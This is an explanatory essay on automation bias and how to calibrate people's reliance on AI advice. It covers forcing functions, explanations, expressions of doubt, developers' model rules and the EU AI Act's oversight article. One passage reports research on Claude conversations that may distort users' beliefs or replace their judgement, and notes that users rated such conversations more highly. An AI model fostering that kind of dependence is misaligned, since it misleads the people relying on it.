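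Across all the questions, the forcing functions did not improve accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with them and 56 per cent without. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, a rough estimate from these averages is that accuracy fell from about 72 to about 67 per cent when the AI was right. This suggests that participants caught more errors but also rejected more good suggestions, as C did.

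The experiment is also weak evidence for asking people to decide first, because the main results combine all three forcing functions and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Making people wait might work just as well, and may be easier to add to an existing system.

People rated the forcing functions as more complex than the immediate suggestions. Those who trusted the AI or liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that picks the design customers say they prefer could therefore end up with the one that encourages over-reliance.

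Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing functions mainly benefit people who enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, those people got the whole task right 11 per cent of the time with forcing functions, compared with 2 per cent without. For the others, the rise from 3 to 6 per cent was not statistically significant. However, both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient to replace, so they may have differed mostly in the harder step of choosing a replacement.

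Researchers have started to test forcing functions with newer AI tools. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which examines AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can increase mental effort and make people perform worse. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mostly tested such measures within a single session. That leaves open whether a doctor who has to enter her own diagnosis first will still think it through after six months, or will type anything to see the AI's answer.

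### Explanations, warnings and objections

Studies conflict on whether explaining advice helps people judge it. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations that highlighted words made participants more willing to accept correct advice. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, an experiment in which 126 people classified images, explanations combined with confidence scores made participants better at rejecting incorrect advice but less willing to accept correct advice. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations from a language model made people rely more on both its correct and incorrect answers.

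One reason may be that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence without working through it. In support of this, Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or the answer came with sources. An explanation is most useful when it makes an error easier to see, but a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can make the error harder to see.

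A more targeted approach is to warn people only when they seem to trust the machine too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada (2020) tested this in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* with 116 people who used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. The drone could inspect automatically, but its reliability could change with the weather. A system monitored how participants relied on the automatic inspection and showed them a cue when their trust seemed too high or too low.

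According to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, these cues improved trust and team performance. Showing them only when needed also means people don't have to constantly watch a reliability display. A later method the paper describes, Pred-RC, decides whether to show a cue by predicting how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without the cue.

The system has to detect when trust is misplaced, which is difficult. In the simulator, reliability depended on weather that the researchers controlled. When a chatbot invents a legal case, there may be no comparable sign that its answer is unreliable. The system also infers trust from behaviour, so it could misclassify tiredness as trust. If it often warns people who have good reason to rely on the machine, they may start to ignore the warnings, as crews do after too many false alarms.

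Jovchevski and colleagues aim their proposals at people who defer to a machine despite contrary evidence, though the proposals could also help people who never look for such evidence. The researchers discuss "reflection machines", which present users with questions about the advice instead of more advice. A doctor might see a question about why the software reached its diagnosis, or whether something unusual about the patient could change it. This is meant to make the doctor form her own view before acting.

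Jovchevski and colleagues also discuss defeaters, which are reasons the system gives for doubting its own recommendation, displayed alongside it. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the data or the process behind a diagnosis, such as a blurred scan. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different diagnosis. If the software suggests condition A, it might also display laboratory results more typical of condition B. They prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias because these show the user contrary evidence.

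A defeater can save effort by showing people where to check. Suppose software makes 100 diagnoses, 20 of them wrong, and shows a defeater for 15 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones. A doctor who investigates only those 35 cases could find 15 of the 20 errors. Only 5 of the other 65 diagnoses are wrong, so skipping the check may be reasonable if an error would do little harm. If the software instead showed a defeater for every diagnosis, the defeaters would not help the doctor choose which ones to check.

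Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that too many defeaters could overwhelm people or become a formality, and that neither tool suits decisions people must make in seconds. They think reflection machines can stay effective by varying their questions and responding to what people write. That is plausible for someone who handles a few difficult cases a day, but less so for someone who handles hundreds. Anthropic raised a similar worry about Claude Code's permission requests, which users can come to approve out of habit.

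They also argue that reflection machines are less likely than other software to cause automation bias, because they ask questions rather than state facts. But a question such as "Have you considered another condition?" might still mislead a doctor into abandoning a correct diagnosis. Jovchevski and colleagues make a philosophical case for these tools and report no new experiment, so it is uncertain whether their users would end up more like B or C.

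### When the machine expresses doubt

A language model's answers can also include warnings. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, in some cases with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. They still followed some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

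The first-person phrase is a humanlike feature that may make reliance more discerning. It could work because it makes clear that the doubt is about the system's own answer. "It's not clear" could instead mean that doctors disagree about the question, in which case looking elsewhere would not help much.

The exact wording of an answer can make a large difference to how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4 per cent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 68 per cent for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92 per cent for "I'm completely sure it's". They also relied on 68 per cent of answers that began "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular confidence. People therefore seem to presume that an answer is good unless it is clearly worded as uncertain.

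Smaller differences between these figures mean little. "I'm pretty sure it's" got 52 per cent, 16 points lower than "I'm fairly sure it's", although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests that the researchers collected only about 25 judgements for each phrase.

Expressions of doubt make people more discerning only if the model expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and flags 20 as uncertain, 10 of which are wrong. If people follow 4 per cent of the flagged answers and 92 per cent of the others, they will follow about 81 per cent of the right answers and 48 per cent of the wrong ones. If the model instead flagged 20 at random, they would follow about 74 per cent of both, so the flags would reduce reliance without making people more discerning.

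Expressing uncertainty in numbers may work less well than expressing it in words. One of the designs that Buçinca and colleagues compared showed people the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was uncertain. People did no better with it than with a plain explanation. Raees and Papangelis also list showing uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. These results do not contradict those of Kim and colleagues, because the tasks and displays were different, but they are a reason not to assume that every expression of doubt will help.

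### Developers' rules on dependence

Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, includes guidance on reliance. Claude should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but reliance that the person would endorse on reflection is acceptable. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills probably does.

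Anthropic also compares AI with doctors and encyclopedias, which people reasonably trust without being able to verify everything themselves. It says such trust is appropriate only if it responds to how reliable the source is, which is close to asking for calibrated trust. But a model can't easily produce calibrated trust by itself, because it often has no information about what a user will do with an answer or whether they will check it.

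OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, deals with emotional dependence and factual uncertainty separately. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section telling its models to support people's relationships with others and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Elsewhere, the Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This ranking favors reserving doubt for answers that are likely to be wrong, which makes expressions of doubt informative.

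There is less evidence that models follow these rules. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97 per cent of test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the tests and graded them automatically. It chose conversations that were hard for its models, so the figures do not show how often the models behave as intended in ordinary use. The tests also concern emotional attachment rather than whether people accept wrong answers about, for example, medicine, so a model could pass every test and still state false things with confidence.

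Commercial pressure may work against such rules. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs or replacing their judgement. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for these effects. As with the forcing functions, a developer who trained a model to earn good ratings could unintentionally make over-reliance worse.

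To test whether a model encourages discerning reliance, a developer could give people questions that the model sometimes gets wrong and record their answers before and after they see its advice. If a new version of the model makes people switch to right answers more often and to wrong answers less often, it has improved their reliance. Testing the model alone can show whether it expresses doubt at the right times, but not whether people heed it.

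### The EU's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must supply each system in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, ignore or override that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". These requirements apply as far as they are appropriate and proportionate.

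High-risk systems include many that employers use to choose job applicants and banks use to judge whether people can repay a loan. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because people rely on it too much, so Article 14 would not normally cover someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from August 2027 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. In July 2026 the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until those dates, providers of these systems have no duty under Article 14 to address automation bias.

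The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The second person adds protection only if their judgement is independent. If each person would approve 80 per cent of false matches, two people judging independently would both approve 64 per cent. If both deferred to the software whenever it reported high confidence, the figure could stay close to 80 per cent.

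For other high-risk systems, a provider might try to satisfy the awareness rule with a warning in the manual. The 2008 training experiment suggests this would be a weak safeguard, because people who had only heard that the aid could fail checked it less than people who had seen it fail. Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, which gives them a reason to offer better training.

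Authority matters because awareness of automation bias is of little use to someone who is not in a position to disagree with the system. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that some institutions make staff write a long justification whenever they depart from a system's recommendation. A loan officer at a bank with this rule may know about automation bias, suspect that the software is wrong about an applicant, and follow its recommendation anyway because he has 30 more applications to finish that day. Asking him for a short reason whether he agrees or disagrees would at least make both choices take the same effort.
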